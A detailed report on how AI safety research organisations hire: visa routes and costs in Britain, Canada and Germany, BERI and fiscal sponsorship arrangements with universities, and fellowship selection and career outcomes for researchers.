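People who graduated in the last five years from one of the world's top 100 universities can also apply for the High Potential Individual visa, which the government plans to extend to graduates of the top 150. Withers considers it particularly useful to charities without a sponsor licence, because the holder can work without sponsorship. The visa normally lasts two years and doesn't lead to permanent residence, so the charity may need a licence later.

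### What Britain charges, and how long settlement takes

Most of the visa's cost is the health surcharge, which NHS Employers puts at £1,035 a year for an adult. A couple coming for three years must therefore pay £6,210 before they travel. A Skilled Worker's employer may also owe the Immigration Skills Charge, now £1,320 a year at the full rate and £480 for small employers and charities. Several research occupations are exempt from the skills charge, but programming isn't.

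In April 2025, a Skilled Worker application from abroad cost £769 for up to three years, the certificate of sponsorship cost £525, and a Global Talent application cost £766. At those rates, a charity's first Skilled Worker would cost £6,450 over three years, including the licence and the skills charge, while a Global Talent researcher would cost £3,871. Both are far less than the $100,000 that an American university could still owe for a similar hire.

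In June 2026 the British government promised to reimburse visa fees for high-growth firms that hire from abroad, according to Koopman (2026), in *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*. The £54 million Global Talent Fund pays the full visa costs of researchers and their families (UKRO, *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*), but the government gave the fund to 12 universities and research institutions. A small alignment charity would probably have to pay visa costs itself.

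Many researchers will soon have to wait longer for settlement, the right to stay permanently. Under plans confirmed in November 2026, a Skilled Worker will normally wait ten years, or five if they earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years. Salmon (2026) points out in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that many postdocs earn less than that. Everyone on Cambridge's research associate scale earns less too. The same person could qualify after five years at an institute that pays £55,000.

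Under the new rules, people earning more than £125,000 can settle after three years, as can a "highest talent group" that the government has yet to define. Salmon thinks this group will probably include Global Talent researchers. If it does, the choice of visa could matter more to a foreign postdoc than the choice of employer. The government intends to apply the rules to people already in Britain.

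### Canada

Before hiring from abroad, a Canadian employer normally needs a labour market impact assessment, in which the government decides whether the hire would harm workers in Canada. The employer pays C$1,000 for each position and usually has to advertise it first.

A non-profit such as LawZero, in Montréal, can use the Global Talent Stream, a faster route for hiring foreign software engineers, data scientists, some mathematicians and a few other occupations. The employer doesn't have to advertise the job, but must pay at least a set wage and agree to a plan for benefiting the Canadian labour market, for example by training local staff. The government aims to process these applications within ten business days. Quebec also has to approve the hire, which adds paperwork and fees that an institute in Toronto would avoid.

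Universities can hire postdocs without the assessment. The researcher must have finished a PhD, or be about to, and take a fixed-term research post in a related field. The employer submits the offer online and pays C$230. A non-profit could try to use this exemption, but it would probably have to convince an immigration officer that its job was a postdoc. Publicly funded universities and their affiliated research institutions can also host a foreign researcher for up to 120 days without a work permit.

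LawZero can hire as easily as a university when the candidate doesn't need an employer's help to get a work permit. Foreign graduates of Canadian universities can often get an open work permit, which lets them work for almost any employer for up to three years. Montréal's universities train many AI researchers, so this may be LawZero's easiest way to hire foreigners early in their careers. American and Mexican citizens can work in Canada in listed professions under the trade agreement that also created the American TN visa.

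Canada's new recruitment money goes mainly to universities. In December 2025 the government launched the Canada Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative, which will spend up to C$1.7 billion over 12 years on more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, according to the University of Calgary. EIG Law's *Canada Launches Global Impact+ Initiative to Attract Top Researchers* lists four programmes, the largest of which provides C$1 billion for research chairs. Only universities that grant degrees and already receive federal research money can apply for the chairs, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026).

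The initiative also funds earlier-career researchers through SSHRC's *Canada Impact+ Research Training Awards*, which offer doctoral students C$40,000 a year for three years and postdocs C$70,000 a year for two. NSERC, another federal research council, reported 659 offers to citizens of 72 countries in the first phase. The awards cover many fields besides AI, so this total doesn't show how many alignment researchers Canada has attracted. According to Particle News, the government also planned a faster route for current and former H-1B holders, which could interest researchers tired of waiting in the United States.

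### The European Union's researcher permit

A 2016 directive requires nearly all EU countries to offer a residence permit for researchers from outside the Union. Ireland and Denmark have their own systems. The researcher needs a doctorate or a degree that gives access to doctoral study, usually a master's.

The permit depends on a hosting agreement between the researcher and a research organisation. The agreement describes the project, its dates, the working conditions and the legal relationship between the two. By signing, the organisation confirms that the researcher is qualified and that the money for the project is available. The immigration authority doesn't have to judge the science. Countries may require the organisation to get official approval before signing such agreements.

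In Germany, universities and mainly publicly funded institutes are approved automatically. A private charity can apply to the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees for approval. If it does research, it can also sign an agreement without approval, but it may then face more questions and a longer wait. An organisation that isn't mainly publicly funded generally has to promise to cover certain public costs, such as deportation, for up to six months after the agreement ends, a commitment that might deter a very small charity.

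The German permit has no fixed salary threshold, but the researcher needs enough money to live on. It usually lasts at least a year, or as long as the project if that is shorter. The holder can spend up to 180 days in any 360 doing research in another participating EU country, and can stay in Germany for up to nine months after the project to look for work. Britain allows 60 days, so the German permit gives someone on a short grant much more time to find their next job.

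A German institute can also use the EU Blue Card, a work permit for skilled employees. In 2026 the job must pay at least €50,700 a year, or €45,934 in shortage occupations and for recent graduates. IT specialists can qualify without a degree if they have three years of relevant experience at graduate level. A self-taught engineer who doesn't qualify as a researcher might get a Blue Card this way if the institute can pay the required salary.

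### Working from abroad

A researcher who stays in their own country needs no visa. An institute without an office there can hire them as a contractor or through a local employer-of-record firm, as FAR.AI does.

A contractor sends invoices, pays income tax and social contributions at home, and gets no sick leave or pension contributions unless the contract provides them. An American institute doesn't normally withhold US tax from a foreigner who does all the work abroad. But if the institute sets the contractor's hours, supplies their laptop and is their only client, the local authorities may decide the contractor is an employee and charge the institute for unpaid social contributions.

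An employer of record appears to cost more but removes most of that risk. For a researcher in Britain on £80,000, the institute would pay £11,250 in employer's national insurance, about £1,300 in minimum pension contributions and perhaps £5,000 to the firm, or 22% on top of the salary. This is less than the roughly 30% that Timaeus added when it converted salaries into contractors' rates. The researcher also gets local employment rights and a payslip that a landlord or bank will accept. Some countries restrict the arrangement, including Germany, which generally treats it as temporary agency work and limits it to 18 months with the same client.

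Most experiments are easy to run remotely, because institutes rent computing power that staff can use over the internet. Remote work on unreleased models is harder, since an AI company may insist on approved devices or a secure office. Some places are almost impossible to hire from. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and American sanctions generally prevent a US charity from paying someone in Iran for research without a licence.

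The effect of remote work on a career is harder to measure. A remote researcher meets fewer of the people whose recommendations employers trust. Someone in India who works with a team in California will also miss many informal conversations unless they work late. A remote job can still produce the papers and references needed for a later Global Talent application. But years spent working remotely from abroad don't count towards settlement in Britain, so a researcher who hopes to move there has a reason not to wait too long.

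The costs below are for one adult applying from abroad and exclude legal and translation fees. The British figures cover three years, except for the High Potential Individual visa, and use April 2025 application fees.

| Country | Route | Eligible employers | Degree or salary test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Skilled Worker | Any with a sponsor licence | No degree; £41,700 or the going rate, with discounts | About £4,400, plus any skills charge and the licence |
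| UK | Global Talent, appointment | Universities and listed institutions | Job must require a PhD or equivalent research experience | About £3,900 |
| UK | Global Talent, grant | Hosts on UKRI's list | Graduate-level role; no salary test | About £3,900 |
| UK | Global Talent, peer review | Any, or none | PhD or equivalent research experience | About £3,900 |
| UK | High Potential Individual | Any | Recent degree from a listed foreign university | About £3,000 for two years |
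| Canada | Global Talent Stream | Any that meets the conditions | Listed occupation; minimum wage for that occupation | About C$1,240, plus Quebec's fees |
| Canada | Postdoc exemption | Mainly universities | PhD finished or nearly finished | About C$470 |
| Germany | Researcher permit | Research organisations, approved or not | Degree that gives access to doctoral study; enough to live on | Up to about €175 |
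| Germany | EU Blue Card | Any | Degree, or IT experience; €50,700, or €45,934 in some cases | Up to about €175 |

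## Can one arrangement combine a university's status with an institute's freedom?

One arrangement can combine a university's status with an institute's freedom only in part. If a separate charity hires an engineer for a university group, the engineer can start within weeks, and the salary doesn't have to fit the university's pay scale. But the engineer isn't a member of the university, and the professor who leads the group still has to follow the university's rules.

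Four arrangements link universities with charities or institutes:

| Arrangement | Who employs the researcher | Who holds the money | Whose rules apply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity hires staff for a university group | The charity | The charity | The charity's for its staff, the university's for the professor and students | The job ends when the group's donations run out |
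| A fiscal sponsor takes on a new group | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor's | The sponsor gets into trouble or refuses an expense |
| A non-profit works beside a university institute | The non-profit | The non-profit | Its own, plus the university's for anyone who keeps a post there | A few people have duties to both |
| An institute funds or hosts an academic | Usually the university | The university for grants, the institute for its own visitors | The university's, plus the host's terms | The two disagree about time or ownership |

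### A charity that hires for university groups

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups working on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and it began by helping CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

In a grant proposal that year, BERI described two early jobs it did for CHAI. CHAI was organising its first conference at short notice, and university staff weren't available outside working hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer. Until then, CHAI's website had been looked after by an incoming doctoral student, who reported that the developer usually finished a task the same day, which left her more time to study AI.

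Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017 to hire contractors and part-time employees for CHAI and to support BERI's own core staff. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* explains that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. Open Philanthropy also thought BERI might later support other academic groups in the same way.

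BERI budgeted $241,400 of the grant for CHAI's contractors over 18 months. A machine learning engineer was at the top of its list, to reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and help CHAI release its software. BERI also wanted a Python developer, an event coordinator, a typesetter, an illustrator and someone for odd jobs. The budget was about $13,400 a month for all six, so most of them can only have worked occasionally.

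Hiring these people outside the university had advantages besides speed. BERI pointed out that much of this work does little for a young academic, whose career depends on papers, but looks good on the CV of an engineer who wants a job in industry. BERI could also try people out, typically on a small two-month project before offering them anything larger, and it budgeted for several trials per role. FHI, at Oxford, had to wait for the contract to end before it could part with someone who was a poor fit.

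The other $162,490 was for BERI's core staff, so for every $100 of contractors' work, donors paid another $67 to run BERI. That is close to the 69% overhead rate Harvard charged on federal grants. But BERI was only a few months old, and its core staff could later serve other groups.

The next award, in January 2019, gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. The reason was that professors and students thought CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Good Ventures also records a later grant of $705,000 that included a year's funding for machine learning researchers hired by BERI, which by then was employing people to do research as well as to support it.

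BERI also became a route into CHAI for beginners. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $1.05 million over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

### BERI beyond Berkeley

BERI now offers its services free to groups at many universities. In its July 2023 call for applications, it gave examples such as buying equipment and food, paying for Uber rides and hiring experts. Donors also send small grants through BERI, such as Open Philanthropy's $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, which might barely be worth the paperwork if it went through a university.

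BERI had 14 university collaborations in early 2022 and was working with 37 groups by January 2024. In April 2026, it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants in 2025. Because BERI also acts as a fiscal sponsor, the latest collaboration count may include projects that aren't university groups.

The best evidence on whether this helps is a survey that BERI sent to 58 of its collaborators, 28 of whom answered in January 2022. On average, they thought 35% of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise. They thought another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of their own time, which leaves about 11% that would have been just as easy without BERI. Of the 23 people who answered a question about harm, only one thought BERI had made any project slower or more difficult.

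These results probably make BERI look more helpful than it was. It mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, half of them didn't reply, and the averages give someone with one project as much weight as someone with ten. Nobody can be sure what would have happened without BERI's help. But the replies were anonymous, and one respondent described the usual processes as "incredibly painful or impossible", which fits Sandberg's story of the 308 emails.

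BERI's help doesn't make up for a lack of university posts. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a 2021 gift from Founders Pledge that was meant partly for BERI's work with FHI. Oxford's hiring freeze was in effect at the time. BERI could supply FHI with contractors, but it couldn't renew a research fellow's contract with the university.

BERI's hires have little job security. BERI advertised a full-time engineering post at a University of Massachusetts laboratory that was funded for at least one year. The engineer was to write software for Seldonian algorithms, a type of machine learning that lets users set safety limits on what a system learns to do. In April 2026 BERI was hiring an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The job was to last six months, and any extension depended on fundraising.

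Researchers can also lose BERI's help. One survey respondent became ineligible after leaving a group and had to move the project's administration to another organisation.

BERI could become as overstretched as the offices its collaborators wanted to avoid. At the start of 2024 it had a core staff of two, and it told applicants for its deputy director post that everyone else it employed worked inside the research groups. The deputy director had spent 35% of her time over the previous year on direct support for universities, including recruitment and payments. By April 2026 BERI had roughly three times as many collaborations. It wanted a deputy director who would do work that a larger organisation would split into five or six jobs, and who would eventually run BERI.

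Working through BERI doesn't make a group less dependent on the field's main donors. According to the EA Forum, BERI had received about $17 million by July 2022. Roughly half came from Jaan Tallinn, directly or through the SFF, and another fifth from Open Philanthropy.

### Fiscal sponsorship of a new group

A group without a university's backing can start work under a fiscal sponsor. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains that the sponsor holds the grant, employs the staff, files the tax returns and checks that the money goes to charitable purposes.

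Sponsorship can be quick to arrange. The founders tell Convergence Analysis on a call what they want to do, who is funding it and when they need to start. The organization then considers whether the project fits its mission, where the money comes from and whether it has room for another group, and promises an answer within two weeks.

Convergence charges about 7% of what the project spends, and SparkWell, another sponsor, also charges 7%. At that rate, a $1,000,000 grant leaves about $935,000 for the work, compared with $909,000 at a university that charges 10% overhead. The university usually also provides an office and a library, which a sponsored group may have to pay for.

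MATS, now one of the larger institutes, began with a link to Stanford while a charity, BERI, handled the money. Longterm Wiki records grants of $1,008,127 to BERI for the programme's second cohort, run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Convergence has likewise sponsored a research partnership with a team in Oxford.

A group with a fiscal sponsor is independent of a university, but not of the sponsor. The sponsor is legally responsible for the money, so it can refuse a purchase or contract that the founders want. A sponsor may also turn a group away because it has no room, which Convergence gives as a common reason for refusal.

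A sponsor's troubles can affect every project it houses. After GovAI left Oxford, its sponsor was the charity later renamed Effective Ventures, which had received money from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses. After those businesses collapsed, the British charity regulator opened an inquiry, and Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27 million. In 2023 it decided to turn its projects into separate organisations. A project that separates from its sponsor needs new contracts, new payroll arrangements and sometimes new visas, even if its own work has gone well.

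Founders outside the US may also have to find a US resident to represent their project. *Seeking US-based co-signer for fiscal sponsorship* describes an applicant who had received a $500 grant through Manifund and was applying for much larger ones. Their chosen American sponsor would accept only a US resident as the project's representative, so they were asking strangers to sign. This is one applicant's account, and other sponsors may be more flexible.

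### A non-profit beside a university institute

LawZero works closely with Mila, its operating partner, but is a separate employer. Yoshua Bengio founded both. Mila is a non-profit, but most of its professors work for the Université de Montréal, McGill and other universities. LawZero can therefore work near a large group of academics and students without putting its own staff on a university pay scale.

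LawZero also controls its own budget, which matters because it spends most of its money on computing. It wants to build "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions about the world without having goals or taking actions of its own. LawZero raised about $30 million before its launch in June 2025. Bengio expected this to fund about 18 months of basic research. A grant from the Gates Foundation that August brought the total to more than $35 million. By February 2026 the team had doubled, and LawZero planned to have more than 100 people within a year.

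A professor on an ordinary project grant could hardly grow a group that fast. But few professors could copy the arrangement, because Bengio is one of the best-known computer scientists in the world and his reputation presumably helped raise the money. GovAI started with far less when it left Oxford.

LawZero's independence has limits. Its board includes Bengio and Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive. If LawZero and Mila wanted the same grant or researcher, Bengio and Pisano would have duties to both organizations, and the board would need someone else to decide. A doctoral student who wants to work on a LawZero project still needs a university to provide a supervisor and grant the degree.

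Public money could bring further limits. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, reportedly with more than $100 million under discussion. LawZero wants its research free of commercial and government pressure, which will be harder if one government provides most of its budget.

### Grants, shared offices and joint posts

An institute can help a professor by giving money or lending people. If FAR.AI gives a professor a grant for an engineer, the university receives the money, takes its overhead and runs its usual hiring search. If FAR.AI instead assigns one of its own engineers to the project, the professor gets help without hiring anyone.

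FAR.AI began by lending out engineers, whom it hired in 2022 to work on projects with other researchers. According to its first advertisement for the job, the engineers would lead collaborations. FAR.AI accepted publications, previous jobs or open-source software as evidence of ability, so a professor could work with someone whom a university panel might have rejected for lack of a doctorate. The disadvantage is that FAR.AI decides where its engineers work next.

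Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley bring together people from several organisations. A visitor from a university may meet possible collaborators and mentors there every day, which helps in a field where employers rely heavily on personal recommendations. The people who allocate desks also have some influence over who gets noticed. But working in a shared office doesn't change a visitor's employer, salary or visa.

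Universities can give institute researchers a visiting post, which usually comes with an email address, library access and the right to attend seminars, but no salary. This gives the researcher some of the university's standing and requires little of either side. But a visitor normally can't act as principal investigator or supervise a doctoral student alone, so the post lacks the powers that make a university career attractive.

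A joint post goes further. The researcher may have two part-time contracts, or the institute may pay the university for part of a professor's time. A professor can also take leave to work elsewhere, as Eva Vivalt did to direct GPI. The university must consent to any of these arrangements, and Oxford refused when Allan Dafoe wanted to combine his post with a job at DeepMind.

### Which university rules still apply

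Professors who work with a charity remain university employees, and most universities limit their outside work. The University of California, for example, generally allows a full-time professor on a nine-month academic contract 39 days of paid outside professional work a year, which is enough to advise an institute one day a week during those nine months. Professors need advance approval to take an executive role in another organisation, such as running an institute.

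Conflicts of interest arise when the same person has influence at both the university and the outside organization, as when a professor sits on the board of a charity that pays for engineers in the professor's own laboratory. The university will usually expect the professor to disclose this, and may ask someone else to approve spending or to supervise a student who also works for the charity.

BERI's *Transparency* lists the charity's own conflict-of-interest policy and code of conduct for all its employees and contractors. An engineer employed by BERI and a doctoral student in the same lab may therefore have to take complaints about the same professor to different organisations.

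Ownership of the research can be harder to sort out. In a 2011 US Supreme Court case, a Stanford researcher had promised to assign his inventions to the university. He then visited a biotechnology company to learn a technique and signed a form that immediately assigned his inventions there to the company. Stanford therefore couldn't sue the company's successor for using the invention. A visiting alignment researcher could create a similar problem by signing a host's standard form without reading it. Releasing the code under an open licence avoids much of the trouble, but everyone who might own the code has to agree, and some safety work is too dangerous to publish.

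Charities can't always save money on benefits by hiring people as contractors. California law treats a worker as an employee unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. An engineer who works full-time under a professor's direction would be hard to classify as a contractor, so the charity may have to pay payroll taxes and provide benefits.

Foreign researchers gain the least from working through a charity. A freelance contract doesn't normally qualify someone for a US work visa. If the charity employs the researcher, it can apply for an H-1B, which may be exempt from the yearly limit if the researcher spends at least half their time furthering the university's research. But the charity must be able to handle the petition, and the grant must last long enough to make it worthwhile.

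A job at the university itself doesn't guarantee a visa either. UC Berkeley's *Program Director (5214C)* (2026), a January advertisement for a staff post, excluded any new H-1B that would require the $100,000 payment. MATS helps fellows at its Berkeley office get J-1 visas, but its autumn 2026 programme lasted only ten weeks.

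## Who can take these jobs, and who is left out?

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment researchers by nationality or country of residence. A survey has recorded their age and sex, and MATS has released detailed figures on applicants to its fellowship. Both sources cover only people who were already in the field or had applied, so they miss anyone whom a visa rule or a lack of savings stopped earlier.

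### Sex, age and place

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that most of their respondents were under 30 and 84% were male. They wrote that men outnumber women by about nine to one, which is consistent with the 84% figure only if about 7% of respondents were neither men nor women. They recruited nearly all of their roughly 125 respondents with a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field discuss their work. Professors and other older researchers are less likely to read it, so the field is probably somewhat older than the sample. Of the respondents, 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, and many of those organisations must have been tiny.

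MATS has a larger sample and a higher share of women. The figures below, from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, cover people who completed an application and stated their gender. "Passed" means mentors judged the applicant good enough for a place.

| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8th | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
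| 9th | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10th (summer 2026) | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Over the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, a difference that chance could easily explain. MATS's selection therefore doesn't seem to explain why men outnumber women in the field. Fewer women apply, and some may leave later or fail to get hired, but nobody has measured how many do. The figures omit about 38% of the summer 2026 applicants, and MATS also trains people for policy work, where the balance may be different. MATS found its data on race too sparse to interpret, so there is still no way to test Sandberg's claim that Oxford's rules kept out under-represented groups.

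The location of employers is the best available clue to where people work. In November 2026 the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, listed 54 employers and collections of jobs, mostly in AI safety. According to their labels, 35 had jobs in the United States, 13 in Britain, one in Asia, and none in Africa or Latin America, though 19 offered remote work worldwide. The labels are incomplete (FAR.AI's office in Singapore doesn't appear), and the charity chose which employers to list. Even so, someone outside North America and Europe will usually have to move or work remotely.

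### Getting into a fellowship

A training fellowship is the main way into technical research for someone without an academic post, and it lets employers see how that person works.

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. An AI model removed those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. After further scoring by AI, 804 people reached the stage of applying to individual mentors. The mentors gave work tests or interviews to 519 of them and ranked 189, of whom 63 went on a waiting list. Chances varied by subject, with offers going to 36 of the 687 people interested in theory but only six of the 277 interested in computing infrastructure.

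In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on forms for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The application also required two references, and yeedrag didn't get an offer. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. It has shortened its main form to under an hour for most people because time is a large part of the burden of applying.

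Someone who applied to ten such programmes, with a 3% chance at each, would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The real chance is lower for most people, because whatever weakened one application will probably weaken the rest.

People who can keep applying do better. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications, but among people who reached the mentors for experimental work, mentors still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had presumably improved in the meantime, and those with little hope may not have tried again, so a second attempt helps less than the raw figures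 suggest.

Who gets a place depends a good deal on luck. In a review of its own selection, MATS (2026) found that scores on its coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so the application may be a better guide to performance among all applicants than it is within that group. Still, many of the people it turned down would probably have done as well as some of those it took.

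### Pay and visas during a fellowship

Most of the large fellowships pay. The table gives the terms of two from MATS and one from MIRI.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Approximate total | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $11,500 | Housing, meals, travel, computing |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $17,700 | Housing, meals, travel, computing |
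| MIRI technical governance, early 2026 | 8 weeks | $1,200 a week | $9,600 | Flights and housing for the first week |

MATS now plans three cohorts a year, which shortens the wait for anyone who misses one. MATS announced that the winter stipend comes with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, so fellows don't need a university's or company's computers.

In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) describe a MIRI fellowship of 40 hours a week, remote by default after an opening week in Berkeley. MIRI wanted only 5 to 20 fellows and said it might split them into smaller groups to fit strong candidates' availability. *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*, a listing that carries a notice that AI generated its text, says that MIRI used the programme to look for full-time staff and offered no visa sponsorship. Because most of the work was remote, the lack of a visa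 ruled out fewer people than it would have at an office, but it would matter much more if MIRI offered a fellow a job in Berkeley.

MATS gives foreigners more help. MATS's *Summer 2025* promised J-1 visas to non-American fellows in Berkeley but offered no visa support to those who chose London. The next year's listing, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, offers London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. If the 2025 terms still apply, the London option mainly helps people who can already work in Britain. MATS also lets exceptional candidates take part remotely, case by case.

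GovAI's fellowship is in person in London, and GovAI can sponsor temporary work visas for three months, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Applicants must spend part of the visa processing time in the country where they applied, which could be awkward for someone with a job elsewhere. GovAI sometimes changes the terms for senior professionals and academics with exceptional records.

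### What fellows do next

In a 2024 survey of people from its first four programmes, MATS found that 49% were in alignment jobs or internships and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. The share of all eligible people still in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

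The 78% figure is close to a rougher estimate for other programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged the profiles by eye, partly with AI tools, so he treats the result as a rough indication. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

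Independent research is paid work only while a grant lasts. One MATS alumnus who had spent years applying for safety jobs wrote that "short term grants is too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Fellows in the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles were funding and their publication record. The closure of the LTFF, which made many of its grants to individuals, has probably made funding harder to get. Other fellows go on to a second fellowship, which means another move and another few months without a permanent job. Clay found that 11% of fellows had done this.

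A fellowship also provides contacts. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2025, 32 said the program had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that those who answered are probably more successful than average.

Entry-level jobs haven't kept up with the number of fellows. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), compiled by one person, lists 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. The count leaves out unadvertised posts and employers without a public job feed. But if MATS takes about 120 people in each of three cohorts a year, it will train about 360 annually, equal to 60% of all the technical researchers counted in *AI Safety Field Growth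 Analysis 2025*. Some will return to a doctorate, start an organisation or work on policy, but many will compete for the few junior jobs.

### What employers say they lack

Employers have described much the same shortage since 2024, but with increasing emphasis on seniority. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on interviews that year, divided researchers into iterators, who run experiments within an existing line of research; connectors, who start new lines of research; and amplifiers, who manage and support other people. Safety teams at the big AI companies mainly wanted iterators. In late 2025 Teichman found that iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations he spoke to expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied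 that it hadn't formally checked.

BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers had most trouble finding people who could lead work with little supervision and who also cared about the risks of AI. They would accept a strong record in another field instead of years in AI safety. BlueDot recommends its own free course to people from other fields, so it has an interest in saying that what they lack is knowledge of AI safety.

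*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey of leaders of organisations, reports that employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI.

Credential requirements explain little of this shortage. Few institutes require a degree, and employers told BlueDot they wanted a record of leading work, which a doctorate doesn't guarantee. A doctorate requirement would also mostly affect beginners, and employers don't report a shortage of beginners.

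Money explains part of the reported shortage of experienced engineers. BlueDot's employers had fewer than 50 staff each and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so experienced engineers may well turn them down. But METR and Redwood now pay as much as AI companies, at least before equity, and funders have far more to give than they did two years ago. Teichman also found that a lack of supervisors limited hiring even where there was enough funding.

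So the field has many senior vacancies but too few people to fill them, and too few junior jobs to train more. An institute with one good supervisor and money for five beginners may sensibly hire only two, and will then have fewer experienced researchers five years later. Teichman also heard of larger organisations that had enough supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers, a problem much like FHI's.

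Visas are the hardest cause to assess. Demand for European citizens suggests that nationality matters for some jobs, perhaps because some public bodies require European citizenship or because employers want to avoid sponsoring visas. However, nobody has published a count of offers that failed because of a visa. Hiring managers also can't report on people who never applied because an employer didn't sponsor visas.

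A reader of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggested another explanation. They argued that the field makes little effort to recruit experienced people from established industries, and that organisations write the wrong job requirements when they can't define what they need. The criticism was more about operations and management than research, but it would also apply to a research employer that considers only people it already knows.

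### Comparing the four filters

Someone who could do the work may still be unable to take a job because they lack a degree, a visa, savings or contacts. The evidence on each barrier is uneven.

| Filter | What the evidence shows | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Universities usually require a doctorate; few institutes do | How many capable people never apply |
| Visa | 14 of 54 entries on the 80,000 Hours list mention sponsorship | How many offers fail or never get made |
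| Short or unpaid work | 30% of surveyed early MATS alumni would have come without a stipend | How many people couldn't afford to apply |
| Contacts | Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at a safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest | How much of the gap is due to the reference |

The degree is the easiest of the four to get around, except at a university. The visa depends heavily on the employer. METR, Redwood, FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center all have the sponsorship label, as do the three big AI companies on the list. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI don't. A missing label doesn't prove that an employer would refuse to sponsor a visa, and Epoch hires remotely, so it may rarely need to.

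The stipend figure comes only from people who attended. If 30% would have attended without pay, most of the others presumably needed at least some, and people with children or debts may have needed more than MATS offered. Fellowships now pay better than most doctoral stipends, but they don't cover the months of study before an application or the gap before the next job.

Contacts are the only filter with a direct comparison behind it, in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Mentors ranked applicants with a referee at a safety organisation more often (19.6% against 7.2%), but these applicants have usually done some safety work, which is a good reason to rank them higher, so the gap need not be favouritism. Among applicants for experimental work who had reached the mentors, having such a referee was on its own a poor predictor of who got ranked, scoring 0.57 on a scale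 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no such referee.

Contacts probably matter more for jobs than for fellowships, given how much weight Teichman's interviewees put on recommendations from researchers they knew. The employers in Barnes's survey advised applicants to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. Doing so costs money, and foreigners may need a visa. People who lack savings or the right passport are therefore likely to have fewer contacts, even if no employer cares where they come from.

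### Four candidates

The four people below are invented. What happens to them is inferred from employers' published terms and the visa rules of December 2026.

**A self-taught engineer in India** is 26, has no degree and has written software for a payments company for six years. He can apply to METR or FAR.AI, neither of which requires a degree. FAR.AI could hire him remotely, which is probably his most realistic route. He has almost no chance of an American H-1B, because six years' experience is too little to substitute for a degree. If it paid enough, a London institute with a sponsor licence could hire him on a Skilled Worker visa, which doesn't require a degree.

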